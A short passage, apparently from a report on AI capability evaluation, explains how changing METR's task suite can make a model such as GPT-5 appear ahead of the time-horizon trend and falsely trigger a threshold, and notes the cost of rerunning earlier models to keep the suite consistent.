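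The opposite error could trigger the threshold falsely. GPT-5's time horizon is 55% longer on METR's new task suite than on the old one, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress at the old suite's pace since 2023. If a developer had calculated the trend from the old suite and tested GPT-5 on the new one, the model would have seemed that far ahead of the trend only because the tasks had changed. Using the same suite for both avoids this, but the developer then has to rerun enough earlier models to recalculate the trend each time the suite changes.
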